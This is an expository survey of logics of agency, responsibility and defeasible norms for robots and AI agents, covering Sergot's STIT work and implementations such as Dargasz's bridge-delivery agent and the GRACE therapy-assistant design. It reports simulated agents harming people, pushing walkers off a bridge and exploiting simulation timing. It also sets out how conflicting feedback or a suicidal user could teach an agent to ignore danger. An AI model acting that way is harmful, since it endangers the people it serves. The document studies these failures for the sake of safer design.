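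Their alternative is roughly that if a accepts, now or at any later moment, the duties follow. This conditional can be true even when a can't accept. However, if a will never be able to accept, it is trivially true whatever duties it contains, so a would have the power to create any duty by accepting. Languages for writing legal rules can instead treat power as a separate concept. eFLINT does this and also gives every duty a holder and a claimant, as *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) explains.

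The positions don't represent change over time either. P E_g ¬C3 means that the gatekeeper may see to it that b's car isn't parked, which could mean stopping it at the entrance or towing it away, and most car parks would treat these differently. In work from 2008, Sergot marks what is true at the start of a transition with 0 and at the end with 1. The rules can then permit the gatekeeper to keep an absent car out, P E_g(0:¬C3 ∧ 1:¬C3), but not to remove one that is already there, ¬P E_g(0:C3 ∧ 1:¬C3).

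### Positions that depend on circumstances

A position also contains no exceptions. If the robot must bring it about that Ann gets her medicine, nothing in O E_r M cancels the duty when Ben falls. Sergot suggests putting positions into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this position applies". *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* similarly builds norms that have descriptive conditions and Lindahl's one-agent positions as consequences.

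Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin developed one version of this idea in 1971, in which a set of norms assigns one answer to every combination of relevant facts. A designer could include exceptions by giving each combination a different position. But 20 yes-or-no facts produce over a million combinations, so this only replaces an endless list of exceptions with a very long table. Default rules with positions as their conclusions would be shorter, but the theory doesn't include them. Markovich and colleagues likewise leave exceptions to privacy rights for future work.

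Even a rule with one condition can be unclear. In Sergot's example, Alice may park only if it is raining. Parking takes time, so the rain could stop before she finishes. The designer has to decide whether it must be raining when she starts, when she finishes or throughout. If a robot takes several minutes to lift a patient, its designer has to make the same decision about every condition on its permission to lift.

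## Who brought it about: groups, accidents and failed compliance

Rules about what agents may bring about are hard to enforce if nobody can tell who brought about an outcome. Suppose robots a and b stand at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. Each can lift its end or leave it alone. If only one robot lifts, the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks. If a lifts and b doesn't, we could hold a responsible for lifting, b for not lifting, both together, or neither.

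Sergot (2008) uses this example in *The logic of unwitting collective agency* to study unwitting agency, which means bringing something about whether or not one intends it, foresees it or knows of it. Neither robot has to know that there is a vase, or even that the other robot exists.

### Two ways to bring something about

Sergot's models consist of states and transitions. A state is how things are at some point, for example with the vase on the table. A transition is a step from one state to the next and includes everything the agents and the environment do in that step. Sergot calls each agent's part of a transition that agent's strand. An agent acts the same way in two transitions if they start from the same state and the agent's strand is the same in both.

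The structure is the same as with choice cells, but with transitions in place of histories, so □A and [a]A work as before. A third formula, [−a]A, means that A is true of every transition from the same starting state in which all the agents other than a act as they do in the current transition.

Sergot then defines two operators:

- **E_a A** is [a]A ∧ ¬□A. What a does guarantees A, and A could have failed.
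- **E⁺_a A** is [a]A ∧ ¬[−a]A. What a does guarantees A, and A could have failed even if all the others had acted just as they did.

Sergot defines two operators for saying that an agent brings something about. The first has the same form as deliberative stit, but he doesn't assume that agents are independent. The second expresses sole responsibility. In his example, two blind robots push against a spring-loaded door, and either is strong enough to hold it shut. Each brings it about that the door stays shut, but neither is solely responsible.

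For the vase, there are four transitions:

| | b lifts | b doesn't lift |
|---|---|---|
| **a lifts** | 1: vase stays | 2: vase falls |
| **a doesn't lift** | 3: vase falls | 4: vase stays |

On transition 2, lifting doesn't guarantee that the vase falls, because the vase stays put on transition 1. Not lifting doesn't guarantee it either, because the vase doesn't fall on transition 4. So neither robot brings about the fall by itself. Their two actions together do guarantee the fall, and it could have been avoided, so the robots bring it about collectively.

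Sergot leaves out mental states partly to find out how much can be said without them, with the idea of adding intention and communication later. He also leaves them out because many systems contain simple parts that don't reason at all. *Norms, Action and Agency in Multi-agent Systems* (Sergot 2010) applies the same logic to people, computer agents and simple reactive devices. This is useful for investigating accidents, because the investigator needs to know only what each device did and what else could have happened.

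### "The others made me do it"

Sergot also uses the operators to separate three versions of a familiar excuse. In each, agent a brought about A and A could have failed:

1. The others' actions had already made A unavoidable. Either robot at the spring-loaded door can say this.
2. The others' actions together guaranteed that a would bring about A, written [−a]E_a A. For example, two trolleys might block a corridor between them, so that robot a stays where it is.
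3. One other agent brought it about that a would bring about A, written E_b E_a A. For example, b might take up the whole doorway.

The third case implies the second, which implies the first. In the third case b also brings about A, because E_b E_a A implies E_b A for this operator. Sergot sees nothing suspicious in this, since it only means that b unwittingly contributes to A as well as to a's action.

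If agents are independent, only the first excuse can be true, because no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something, and neither can all the others acting together. This seems too strict for robots in corridors, where one robot often leaves another no option but to wait.

### Kinds of failed compliance

Sergot's *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (2008) distinguishes system norms, which express what the designer wants from the whole system, from agent-specific norms, which guide one agent. An agent-specific norm must concern things the agent can sense and do. "Don't let the vase fall" is no use to a robot that can't see the vase, but "lift when your light comes on" might help.

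A system can violate its norms even when all its agents follow theirs. Sergot regards such cases as common and often desirable. If the two lights come on at different times, for example, both robots obey and the vase still breaks, so a designer can't infer from a broken vase that either robot misbehaved.

Sergot marks a transition red(a) if agent a breaks its own norms in it. He requires the label to depend only on what the agent does, so if the agent acts the same way in two transitions from the same state, either both are red(a) or neither is. He calls this the absence of "moral luck" and defends it as a practical requirement on norms for machines rather than a principle of ethics.

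Take the earlier pair of robots that can't both go through a doorway in the same step. Suppose an alarm sounds and a's rule is to leave the room, while b has no rule about leaving:

| Transition | Did a comply? | Given what b did, could a have complied? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both stay | no | yes | avoidable |
| 2: a leaves | yes | yes | none |
| 3: b leaves | no | no | unavoidable |

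Sergot writes unavoidable failure as [−a]red(a) and avoidable failure, which he calls sub-standard behaviour, as E⁺_a red(a). Given the ban on moral luck, every failure is exactly one of these. In the degenerate case, □red(a), agent a breaks its norms whatever anyone does. Sergot thinks no well-designed set of norms should allow this.

On transition 3, E_b red(a) is also true, because b's departure guarantees that a breaks its rule. A designer could therefore consider adding a rule against putting other robots in this position. Sergot has implemented the logic in a model checker, a program that tests whether formulas are true in a model. One of his aims is to find out how a system behaves if every agent follows a rule like this.

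He also mentions inadvertent failures and an agent that does "the best that it can" but fails because of others. The table doesn't contain enough information to identify these cases. On transition 3, for example, the model records only that agent a stayed, not whether it was waiting at the door or switched off.

Suppose we model attempts instead, and a's rule is to be out of the room at the end of the step. If both robots try to leave, they get stuck. If a tries and gets stuck, it has still done its best, in the sense that trying would have worked if b had waited, while waiting would never have worked. This is similar to Horty's comparison of actions by dominance. But the rule now allows moral luck, because the same attempt can comply or fail depending on what b does. To separate inadvertent failures from deliberate ones, we would also need to represent what the robot knew.

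Together with the ban on moral luck, independence would make the unavoidable category almost useless. Under independence, b's action can't limit a's options, so if a breaks its rule whatever it does given b's action, every action open to a breaks the rule. By the ban on moral luck, those actions break it whatever b does, so the failure is degenerate. The only unavoidable failures would then come from the rules themselves. A designer who wants to excuse a robot because another one got in its way needs to drop one of the two assumptions, and Sergot drops independence.

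### Contributors and bystanders

The definition of E_a extends to groups. A group G brings about A if its members' actions together guarantee A and A could have failed. On transition 2, robots a and b bring about the fall of the vase. If robot c is cleaning a window nearby, the definition also makes the group of all three responsible, because adding members never removes a guarantee.

Responsibility passes from a group to a subgroup only if the subgroup's own actions were enough to bring about the result. Neither a nor b brings about the fall alone, so neither is responsible for it individually.

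In his 2021 work on actual cause, Sergot therefore looks for minimal sufficient sets. A set of agents is minimal sufficient for A if its members' actions guarantee A and no smaller set's actions do. An agent in at least one such set is a contributor, and the rest are what Belnap and Perloff call "mere bystanders". In the vase example, the only minimal sufficient set is {a, b}, so c is a bystander. Robot b is a contributor even though it only stood still.

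In 2008, Sergot tried also requiring that the agents outside the group couldn't have guaranteed the result without it, and found that this gives wrong answers. Suppose it takes two agents to hold a door shut. If three are pushing, each pair passes the test, because the one agent left over isn't strong enough. If four are pushing, no pair passes, because the other two would have held the door. So adding a fourth agent would mean that no pair was holding the door shut, which Sergot says "cannot be right".

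Lawyers have a similar problem with the "but-for" test, under which a person's action caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If two people each do enough to cause the harm, neither person's action counts as a cause. Under the NESS test, an action counts as a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions.

Sergot uses the example of a bomb to compare the two ideas. Officer a works with technicians c and d, and officer b works only with technician c. The bomb explodes if at least one officer and one of her own technicians press their buttons together. Suppose a, b and c press their buttons and d doesn't.

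The minimal sufficient sets are {a, c} and {b, c}. Each pair guarantees the explosion whatever the others do. Nobody can guarantee it alone, and the two officers can't guarantee it without a technician.

Now we work in the other direction and ask whose actions were needed. We let some agents act differently, keep everyone else's actions fixed, and check whether the explosion is still guaranteed:

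| Agents who may act differently | Is the explosion still guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| a | yes, by b and c |
| b | yes, by a and c |
| c | no |
| d | yes, by a and c, or by b and c |
| a and b | no |

The smallest sets that remove the guarantee are {c} and {a, b}. Only c cannot use the but-for defence, because officers a and b can each point out that the other pressed. But together these sets contain the same people as the minimal sufficient sets, namely a, b and c. Sergot proves that the two methods always identify the same contributors. If d had pressed too, all four would have been contributors and nobody would have been necessary alone.

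In Sergot's analysis of the 2016 Brexit referendum, both Leave voters and abstainers contributed to the Leave result. Each abstention reduced the number of Leave votes needed to guarantee a win. Remain voters were bystanders, but they could have contributed by voting differently. Sergot separates them from "impotent bystanders", who couldn't have made any difference. Contributors aren't necessarily to blame, since an abstainer with no reason to vote might have done nothing wrong.

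### When the result depends on chance

These definitions require an agent's action to guarantee the outcome, which the actions of people and robots seldom do. Suppose a or b can carry a precious vase outside, where rain would ruin it. Robot a carries it out, it rains, and the vase gets wet. But it might not have rained, so a's action didn't guarantee the damage, and a isn't responsible under E_a.

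It is hard to decide whether a is responsible by comparing the result with what would have happened had a acted differently. If we require that the vase would definitely have stayed dry otherwise, a is not responsible, because b might have taken it outside instead. If we require only that the vase might have stayed dry, the test is too weak, because it also makes a responsible for the rain. It rained, and it might not have rained had a left the vase inside.

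Sergot solves this by holding the other agents' actions fixed and asking whether a could then have ensured a different result. Could_a B is true if there is a transition in which all the other agents act as they actually did and everyone's actions together guarantee B. Robot b didn't move the vase. If we keep that fixed and let a leave the vase inside, it stays dry whatever the weather. So Could_a ¬Wet is true, and because the vase is in fact wet, a is responsible in this weaker sense. By the same test, a isn't responsible for the rain, because nobody could have guaranteed dry weather. Robot b isn't responsible for the wet vase either, because b couldn't have kept it dry given that a carried it out.

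For groups, Sergot looks for the smallest sets of agents that could have ensured a different result. Suppose a firing squad of eight all fire at once. No single shot is certain to kill, but on this occasion every shot is fatal. Only all eight together could have ensured that the victim lived, so this definition picks out the group of eight. Sergot also considers a second definition, which covers those whose actions guaranteed that death was possible. Each of the eight satisfies it individually. He proves that the two definitions always cover the same people overall, though they may group them differently.

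The weaker test fits accidents much better, but it ignores probability. Under this test, if the vase gets wet, a robot that left it outside under a clear sky is as responsible as one that left it out as a storm arrived. That may be acceptable for identifying a cause, but not for deciding how careless the robot was.

### The jumper, the sniper and the screamer

Sergot found a more serious limit with a person, j, who stands on top of a tall building and may jump. A jump is certain to be fatal. If j jumps, a sniper, s, may shoot, but s can't shoot unless j jumps. There are three possible transitions:

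| | Does j die? |
|---|---|
| j jumps and s shoots | yes |
| j jumps and s doesn't shoot | yes |
| j doesn't jump and s doesn't shoot | no |

On the first transition, both j and the sniper s bring about j's death. The sniper shoots only on that transition, so shooting guarantees that j dies, and j could have lived. It doesn't seem unreasonable to say that the sniper brings about the death.

Suppose that s is an onlooker who may scream if j jumps and otherwise stays quiet. The table is the same except that "screams" replaces "shoots". The logic therefore implies that the onlooker brought about the death by screaming.

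In a third version, j reacts to s instead. A scream always startles j into jumping, though j might also jump without one. This gives the same three transitions, but now it seems right to hold s responsible.

A model of this kind records only which combinations of actions are possible. In all three stories there is no transition where s acts and j stays on the roof, but this doesn't show whether the jump caused the scream or the scream caused the jump. Sergot concludes that STIT doesn't model causal dependence, and that his definitions give the right answers only if the agents' actions are causally independent.

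The same problem affects the classification of failed compliance. Robot a's failure to leave the room on transition 3 seemed unavoidable because b was going through the doorway. But b might have waited to see whether a was going, and left only because a stayed. In that case a could easily have complied, though the three transitions are the same. So dropping independence allows a failure to be excused because another robot was in the way, but the model doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the excuse is valid.

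### Splitting the step in two

One repair is to put the actions in order. First j chooses whether to jump, and then, if j has jumped, the onlooker chooses whether to scream. At the first moment j could live or die, and jumping guarantees death, so j brings about the death. By the second moment the death is settled, so screaming doesn't bring it about. If the scream instead comes first and triggers the jump, the scream brings about the death, and the jump doesn't because j no longer has an alternative. Independence holds at each moment in both models.

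This works well for the onlooker, but the first model also fits the sniper, who shoots somebody already certain to die, so the sniper doesn't bring about the death either. To treat the sniper and the onlooker differently, the designer has to describe the result in more detail, for example as "j dies of a gunshot", because the order of the actions doesn't show how the death happened.

The verdict in the doorway example also depends on the order in which the agents act. If b leaves first and a then has no way out, every transition open to a breaks a's rule. An investigator who tested only that second step would blame the rules, so the investigator also has to look at what b did in the first step.

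Sergot warns that more detailed models are "not a panacea", because there are many ways to add time and people sometimes have good reason to treat a sequence of actions as a single step. A designer who splits every step has a larger model to check and must decide where to stop splitting.

Sergot sketches another approach, in which the modeller states whose actions depend on whose. To decide whether an agent could have ensured a different result, we hold fixed only the actions that don't depend on that agent's. If the onlooker s screams after j jumps, the jump stays fixed, so s couldn't have saved j and isn't responsible. But j is responsible, because j could have ensured survival by staying put. If the scream triggers the jump, neither could have ensured survival alone, but both together could, so they are jointly responsible. These answers seem right, though Sergot points out that the method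 doesn't fit the usual STIT models.

*Causal Agency and Responsibility* (2021) adds action types to STIT to represent agents who interfere with each other. For instance, when two robots push a trolley in opposite directions, their pushes oppose each other even if neither robot stops the other, and the set of possible outcomes may not show this.

### From cause to blame

Even a correct account of causes doesn't settle who deserves blame. Criminal law usually also requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, and Broersen has used STIT with knowledge and obligation to distinguish several kinds. The robot with two identical bottles shows why more than one kind is needed. Suppose one bottle contains Ann's medicine, the other would make her ill, and the robot gives her the wrong one. It has brought about her illness in every version of the story, but there are at least four possibilities:

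- It had no reason to think that either bottle was dangerous.
- It knew that one was dangerous, but not which.
- It knew that this was the dangerous one.
- It gave her this one in order to make her ill.

Sergot's operator treats all four cases alike. The first three differ in what the robot knows, and the fourth also differs in what it intends. In the second case, the robot is at fault if it could have asked the nurse, even though it didn't know that its choice would harm Ann.

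Ramírez Abarca and Broersen have extended Horty's theory of obligation to include beliefs, duties that depend on those beliefs, and intentions, so that the logic can represent more of what responsibility involves. In the earlier case of the doctor misled by a mistake in the patient's chart, for example, we can say that she caused the death without blaming her for it, and ask who made the mistake.

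Knowledge is harder to model when several agents cause the harm together. If agents know only what their own present actions guarantee, as in Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic of objective and subjective oughts, robot a can never know that the vase is about to fall. A designer who wants to distinguish careless robots from unlucky ones therefore has to let them learn about each other's actions.

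If a robot plans its actions, an engineer could treat the goals in its plan as its intentions. But a simple device that closes a door whenever a sensor trips has no plan to inspect, so an investigation can only establish what it unwittingly brought about.

Adding mental conditions also can't correct a mistake about causes. Suppose the onlooker wants the jumper to die, knows that the fall will be fatal, and screams with delight. In the single-step model, the onlooker brings about the death, so a test for blame that combined causation, knowledge and desire would count the onlooker as blameworthy even though the scream had no effect.

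## Default reasoning built into artificial agents

The care robot exists only on paper so far, but researchers have built default rules into working programs. One program works out a doctor's duties towards a patient who refuses treatment. Another controls a simulated delivery robot that sometimes pushes one person into a river on its way to rescue another. These programs are small, and none uses all of Horty's logic.

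### Covid rules and a refused examination

Horty suggested treating an ordinary "ought", such as "you ought to get vaccinated", as a rule with exceptions. Dennis and Perea del Olmo turned this idea into a program in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning* (2021). The program uses defeasible logic, which is related to Horty's logic and translates easily into Prolog, a programming language in which the user enters facts and rules and then asks questions about them.

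Defeasible logic has three kinds of rules. Strict rules have no exceptions, defeasible rules work much like default rules, and defeaters can block a conclusion but can't support one. A rule applies when its premises hold. Leaving strict rules aside, a conclusion follows if at least one applicable rule supports it and every applicable opposing rule is outranked by an applicable supporting rule.

The first test was a set of Covid rules:

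- **d1:** everyone ought to get vaccinated
- **d2:** everyone ought to wear a face mask
- **d3:** people with a medical reason not to get vaccinated have no duty to do so (d1 < d3)
- **d4:** people with a mask exemption have no duty to wear one (d2 < d4)
- **d5:** unvaccinated people ought not to go to work
- **d6:** unvaccinated people ought not to go to the pub
- **d7, a defeater:** key workers have no duty to stay away from work (d5 < d7)

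Ms C and Ms L are both unvaccinated. Ms C is also a key worker with a medical reason not to get the vaccine. The program gives them these duties:

| | Ms C | Ms L |
|---|---|---|
| **Get vaccinated** | no | yes |
| **Wear a mask** | yes | yes |
| **Stay away from work** | no | yes |
| **Stay away from the pub** | yes | yes |

The designer can add an exception without touching the rule it limits, which is useful when the rules change quickly.

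Rule d7 resembles Horty's exclusion rules, because it cancels a duty to stay away from work without creating a duty to go in. But d7 is a defeater, so it blocks that duty whichever rule it comes from, unless the rule is ranked above d7, whereas Out(d5) would remove only d5. If we added d8, "infected people ought not to go to work", and forgot to rank it above d7, an infected key worker would have no duty to stay away from work. If d7 concluded Out(d5) instead, d8 would still apply.

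The program also has no rival extensions. When two unranked rules contradict each other, neither conclusion follows. An "ought" in this language covers one act at a time, so in the case of the drowning twins, the program can't express a duty to save one twin or the other. If the designer enters only the two rescue duties, both follow, although nobody can perform both. If the designer adds that each twin's danger is a reason not to save the other, neither follows.

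The second test comes from a discussion of medical ethics. Mrs A is 88, and her haemoglobin has fallen from 12 to 4 in six months. She may have a stomach bleed that will kill her without treatment. The doctors need to examine her before they can treat her, but she refuses.

The rules give the doctor duties to examine a patient who would otherwise die, obtain her consent, and treat her. Her refusal defeats these duties. But anaemia casts doubt on whether she is in her right mind. If she isn't, her refusal doesn't count and the doctor ought to consult her next of kin. A living will, which records a decision she made in advance, outweighs this doubt.

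| What the program knows | What the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| Mrs A has low haemoglobin and anaemia | obtain consent, examine, treat, consult next of kin |
| She has also refused treatment | the same four things |
| She has also made a living will | nothing |

The answers look reasonable, but the second is hard to derive from the published definitions. The program encodes Mrs A's refusal as a fact, and no defeasible rule can overturn a fact, so the refusal should have blocked treatment. A safer version would record only that she said no, and use a defeasible rule to conclude that she has refused consent. Doubts about her state of mind could then defeat that rule.

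The living will rule is also risky, because it lets the agent infer that Mrs A is in her right mind now from a document that shows what she wanted earlier. Even if her living will were about something else, the rule would still lead the agent to treat a confused refusal as valid.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo report two other faults. The program lists "obtain consent" and "examine" as separate duties, without showing that consent must come first or that the examination depends on the answer. They could have made consent a premise of the duty to examine, but then they would have needed a separate rule about asking for it. In practice, the doctor asks for consent because an examination is needed. Adding times to the facts would help, but it would make the rules harder for doctors to read.

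The other fault concerns means to an end. They entered the rules that governments ought to enable international travel and that vaccine passports would enable it, but the program couldn't conclude that governments ought to introduce the passports. They suggest that if X leads to Y, and someone ought to do Y, the logic should be able to infer that they ought to do X. That inference is too broad, because flooding a building puts out a fire, but a robot with a duty to put out a fire shouldn't always flood the building.

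Inferring a means from an end is safer when the means is necessary, and Horty's logic already supports this inference. If W contains Travel → Passports, every extension that contains Travel also contains Passports. Choosing between several sufficient means requires comparing their results, and neither logic provides a way to do this.

### Learning priorities from past decisions

Dennis and Perea del Olmo wrote their rules and priorities by hand, and they point out that the program's answers are ethical only if those rules and priorities are right. In Canavotto and Horty's (2022) approach, a machine instead builds up its priorities one decision at a time. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, compares this to the way judges follow precedent. Horty (2025) describes the common law as a system in which earlier decisions constrain later courts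 but leave them free to deal with new situations.

Horty's model of precedent describes each case by a set of factors, each of which favours one side. A decision has an outcome and a reason, which consists of one or more factors that favour that outcome. The decision ranks this reason above every combination of the losing side's factors. If we add more factors to the winning reason, it still wins. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2025) describe this as *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a reason that beat strong opposition also beats weaker opposition.

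Starting from a consistent set of decisions, a new decision is allowed if it doesn't reverse a ranking that an earlier one established.

In a hypothetical case, Ann has got out of bed against advice, and a care robot has to decide whether to tell the nurse. The first time, Ann is dizzy, the room is dark and she has asked for privacy. A supervisor decides that the robot should tell the nurse because Ann is dizzy. This decision ranks {Dizzy} above {Privacy}.

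The next day Ann is dizzy again and wants privacy, but the room is light. If the robot kept quiet to protect her privacy, it would rank {Privacy} above {Dizzy}, which contradicts the first decision, so it has to tell the nurse. The light makes no difference because darkness wasn't part of the supervisor's reason.

On the third day, Ann is dizzy and wants privacy, and the nurse is busy with an emergency. The supervisor may now decide either way. The supervisor can tell the robot to keep quiet because of Ann's privacy and the emergency together, which ranks {Privacy, Emergency} above {Dizzy}, but can't give privacy as the only reason.

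This method can combine reasons in a way that a plain ranking of rules can't. Max wouldn't go to an inconvenient wedding to see only Aunt Olive or only Aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both. Based on his decisions, inconvenience can outrank {Olive} and {Petunia} individually but rank below {Olive, Petunia} without contradiction.

However, the method assumes that each factor always favours the same side and that extra factors for one side never weaken its case. Dancy would reject the first assumption. The second fails when two symptoms each suggest the same disease on their own but together suggest a different one. The order of decisions also matters. If a tired supervisor makes a bad first decision, later supervisors have to follow it in similar cases or find a new factor that distinguishes theirs.

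Canavotto proposes a robot childminder as an application. This kind of learning seems suitable for it because parents who can't list every rule in advance can still say afterwards what the robot should have done and why.

### A delivery robot with a moral judge

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built and tested an agent that learns its default rules from feedback. It learns everything else by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn rewards.

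The agent operates in a simulated seven-by-seven grid, where a narrow bridge connects the two shores of a river. It has to deliver a package to the far shore. One person walks across the bridge, and another walks along the shore and may fall into the river. In the basic version, if the agent steps onto an occupied square of the bridge, it pushes the person there into the water. Anyone in the water drowns unless the agent reaches them in time.

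The agent starts with no moral rules. At each step it does the following:

1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts from the simulator, such as "someone is in the water".
2. It works out which duties no single next action can satisfy together, and adds this to W.
3. It finds the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one at random.
4. If the scenario includes a duty to rescue someone, a neural network trained for rescues takes over. Otherwise the agent carries on with its delivery, while a filter blocks any action likely to break its other duties.
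5. If the judge objects, the agent receives the duty it should have followed and the reason for it.

Suppose the agent ignores somebody in the water. The judge tells it "rescue, because someone is in the water", and the agent adds the rule InWater ⇒ Rescue. It also ranks this rule above every rule in the scenario it based its action on. It learns OnBridge ⇒ ¬Push in the same way, and later learns which of the two rules has priority.

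The judge in the experiments was another program, which ranked rescuing above not pushing. After 100 runs with feedback, the agent had learned both rules and their ranking. Dargasz then tested it 1,000 times against an agent with a single network, trained on combined rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing:

| | Agent with default rules | Agent with combined rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliveries** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
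| **Runs with someone in the water** | 631 | 874 |
| **Rescues** | 631 | 874 |
| **People pushed off the bridge** | 44 | 0 |

The first agent did what the judge had taught it. It pushed people only in the 44 cases where its two duties conflicted. It made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery, which ended the run, before anybody fell in.

But the second agent got a better result: it waited one step for the bridge to clear and still reached the person in time. Dargasz argues that it had simply learned how long people in this simulation take to drown, which a real robot wouldn't know. That objection is fair, especially as the agent had also learned to wait at the exact spot where the walker would fall.

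Even so, the conflict in those 44 cases came partly from the design. The rescue network proposes only one next action, and any other action counts as failing to rescue. Waiting briefly therefore broke the duty to rescue, even when there was plenty of time. The opposite ranking might have worked better in these cases, since the agent would have waited until the bridge was clear and then gone to help.

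Dargasz also made the results uncertain and started each run in the middle of the conflict. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step and a 50% chance that a collision pushes someone in, the agent made 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed 456 people in. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it made 413 rescues and pushed 450 people in. Its rules contain no probabilities, so it did not adjust its choices to the odds. Dargasz sees some advantage in this because a tiny change in the odds can't cause a sudden change in behaviour, but accepts that judges should be able to teach the agent to consider likely results.

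The agent also failed in ways unrelated to its rules. In a version with two bridges, someone stood permanently on the left one, and the agent learned to use the right. When Dargasz moved this person to the right bridge, the agent pushed people 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting a single conflict. It still had the rule against pushing, but the network that predicts collisions hadn't learned that the right bridge was dangerous, a problem that proving the rules correct would not have revealed.

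The agent and the judge also understood the same duties differently. The judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge, but the agent had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge also expected it to rescue whoever fell in first, but the agent went to whoever was nearest. Feedback couldn't correct either difference because it contained only a duty and a reason that the agent already knew.

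The agent uses Horty's fixed priorities and his simple definition of defeat. It can't exclude rules or reason about priorities. It also leaves out the test for circular support, which is harmless as long as every rule leads directly from a fact to a duty. Its random choice between scenarios fits the disjunctive account, since saving either twin would satisfy the disjunctive duty. It improves on the lunch example in one respect, because the agent works out from its available actions that two duties conflict, so the designer doesn't have to enter this.

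The learning procedure has a gap that looks dangerous. If a second judge objects to a rescue and tells the agent that it should have avoided pushing, the published algorithm adds the new ranking without removing the old one, so each rule outranks the other. Whenever the rules conflict, both are defeated, the only proper scenario is empty, and the agent delivers its package just as it would if nobody were in danger. Canavotto and Horty's test would reject the second judge's decision, because it reverses the first judge's decision on the same facts.

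Emery Neufeld and colleagues had earlier used defeasible rules to filter the actions of a learning agent, for example to stop a "vegan" Pac-Man from eating ghosts. As Dargasz points out, their rules are fixed in advance and only forbid actions. The agent on the bridge can learn new rules and abandon its task to help somebody.

### GRACE and the therapy assistant

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to almost any AI agent, including one based on a language model. They object that in most current agents a single trained system handles both goals and moral limits, so nobody can see which moral considerations affected a decision or correct them separately.

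GRACE surrounds the original agent with other parts:

- **The moral module** identifies the morally relevant facts, applies default rules to them and lists the permitted kinds of action.
- **The decision-making module** contains the original agent, which chooses a particular action.
- **The guard** checks that this action is of a permitted kind, and blocks it if not.
- **The moral advisor** is a person, committee or other authority outside the system that objects to bad actions and gives reasons.

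The moral module works with kinds of action, such as "protect this information", because moral rules seldom specify the exact words a chatbot should produce. The guard must then determine whether a particular message or phone call counts as an action of that kind, which is difficult.

The example is a hypothetical therapy assistant. It starts with two rules, which contain a variable x so that they can apply to any piece of information or any wish:

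- **d1:** Private(x) ⇒ Protect(x)
- **d2:** Wish(x) ⇒ Follow(x)
- d1 < d2

A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is private, so d1 applies and the assistant may not reveal it. Without revealing the location, the assistant can't usefully alert anyone, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds d3, Harm(x) ⇒ Report(x), and ranks it above d1.

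The patient then resends the message and asks the assistant not to intervene. This triggers all three rules. Reporting the risk would reveal the location, so d3 defeats d1. Reporting also conflicts with the patient's wish, but the advisor has never ranked d2 against d3. The moral module therefore permits either action, and the decision-making module chooses, perhaps by estimating the danger and the chance that help would work. If it chooses to call for help, the guard checks that the assistant is dialling an emergency number.

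The design shows which priority is missing, but it leaves a life-or-death decision to the part of the system that GRACE was meant to control. A cautious designer could make the assistant contact a human whenever serious duties conflict and have no ranking.

A less obvious problem arises if the assistant respects the patient's wish. It then reports nothing, so it doesn't follow d3. But d3 is still triggered and still defeats d1, which leaves the assistant with no duty to keep the patient's location private. The same feature of Horty's simple definition is why Ann lost her blanket. His revised definition fixes the problem here too, because in a scenario that contains d2, d3 can defeat d1 only by replacing d2, and d3 doesn't outrank d2. If the assistant followed the wish, it would then have to protect the location.

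GRACE handles feedback better than the agent on the bridge does. When the advisor objects, the moral module checks whether the required action was on its list. If not, the rules need changing. If so, the module passes the complaint to the decision-making module or the guard.

Jahn and colleagues mention two prototypes, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a full version. They plan to measure how much performance the agent loses, how reliably it follows its rules, and whether real people can give it useful advice. The therapy example illustrates the design but provides no evidence on these questions.

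### Who supplies the facts and the rules

In all these designs, a rule applies only after something recognises that its premise is true. The agent on the bridge gets information from the simulator about whether somebody is in the water. For Mrs A, a person types in the facts and can make mistakes. The published list assigns low haemoglobin to "mrsa" and anaemia to "mrs", which Prolog treats as two different patients. The error is harmless only because another rule infers anaemia from low haemoglobin.

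The therapy assistant has a much harder task because it has to decide whether a message reveals a foreseeable risk of harm. "I could die of embarrassment", for example, mentions dying but reveals no such risk. If the assistant misses a real threat, the default d3 never applies, however high its priority.

Some of these judgements can also be learned from cases. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty let earlier decisions constrain the steps between basic facts and the final outcome. For instance, if an adviser decided that a patient who has given away their belongings and stopped sleeping is at risk, later decisions about who is at risk would have to be consistent with that one, whatever the assistant then does about the risk.

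Somebody also needs the authority to make such decisions. Jahn and colleagues allow this advisor to be a user, an overseer, an expert committee or a set of publicly agreed principles. For the therapy assistant, making the user the advisor would be a serious mistake, because a suicidal patient could teach the assistant to rank the patient's wishes above reporting harm.

Dargasz thinks that not just anyone should judge, and worries that relying on public opinion would mean assuming that whatever most people approve of is right. Possible remedies include involving ethicists, choosing the judges by voting or public debate, and starting the agent with a few widely accepted rules. Dennis and Perea del Olmo mention GenEth, a program that learns priorities from cases on which ethicists agree. However, ethicists may agree most easily on cases where a robot needs the least help, and somebody still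 has to choose the ethicists.

### Translating written norms

Hospitals and governments already have thousands of pages of rules, so a designer would rather translate them than write new ones. In *Towards a generalized Reason model*, Thoelke (2024) describes acquiring norms as an open problem and says that people either write formulas by hand or use machine learning to extract norms from data.

Programs could extract simple norms from sentences before people used large language models to do this. The system in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) parses a sentence into logical statements and looks for a behaviour and the context it applies to. If it already has a norm for that behaviour in that context, it stores the sentence as further evidence. Otherwise it adds a new norm.

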